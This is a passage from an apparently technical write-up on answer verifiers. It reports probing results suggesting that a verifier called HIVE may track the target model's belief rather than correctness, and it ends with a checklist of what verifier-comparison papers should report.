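When Lu applied this direction from math to films or from films to math, it tracked belief in all eight tests. It scored endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in 57% to 87% of pairs, so it detected errors worse than chance on these cases. Lu also computed one direction for belief with correctness held constant, and one for correctness with belief held constant. In the other domain, the belief direction still predicted belief, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, but the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44.

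These are unusual answers, and Lu doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary use. The probes are also simple averages, while HIVE's verifier takes the text as input and learns a much more flexible rule from tens of thousands of labels. The result is most relevant to claims about transfer. HIVE still outperformed the control on two unfamiliar benchmarks, but a signal of Dream's own belief could produce that lead as easily as a signal of correctness.

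The target model's belief in an answer can't reveal an error that the model is sure of, and asking the model is an easier way to measure that belief. A developer could therefore add the target model's own P(True) score to the text-only control to see how much of HIVE's gain remains, then measure AUROC separately on the answers to which the target model gives a high P(True).

### A reporting checklist

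A paper that claims one verifier is better than another should report:

- which model or people labelled the test answers, how often an audit found mistakes under each label, and whether the lead holds under an independent grader;
- how many right and wrong answers the test set contains, since prevalence and the size of the rarer class both affect the results;
- the scores of a text-only verifier trained on the same labels, and of simple baselines such as answer length;
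- a paired confidence interval for the difference, resampled by question;
- the number of training runs and the spread between them;
- AUROC within questions, or the gain over a question-only verifier if there is one answer per question;
- results on wrong answers that the target model endorses and right answers that it rejects.
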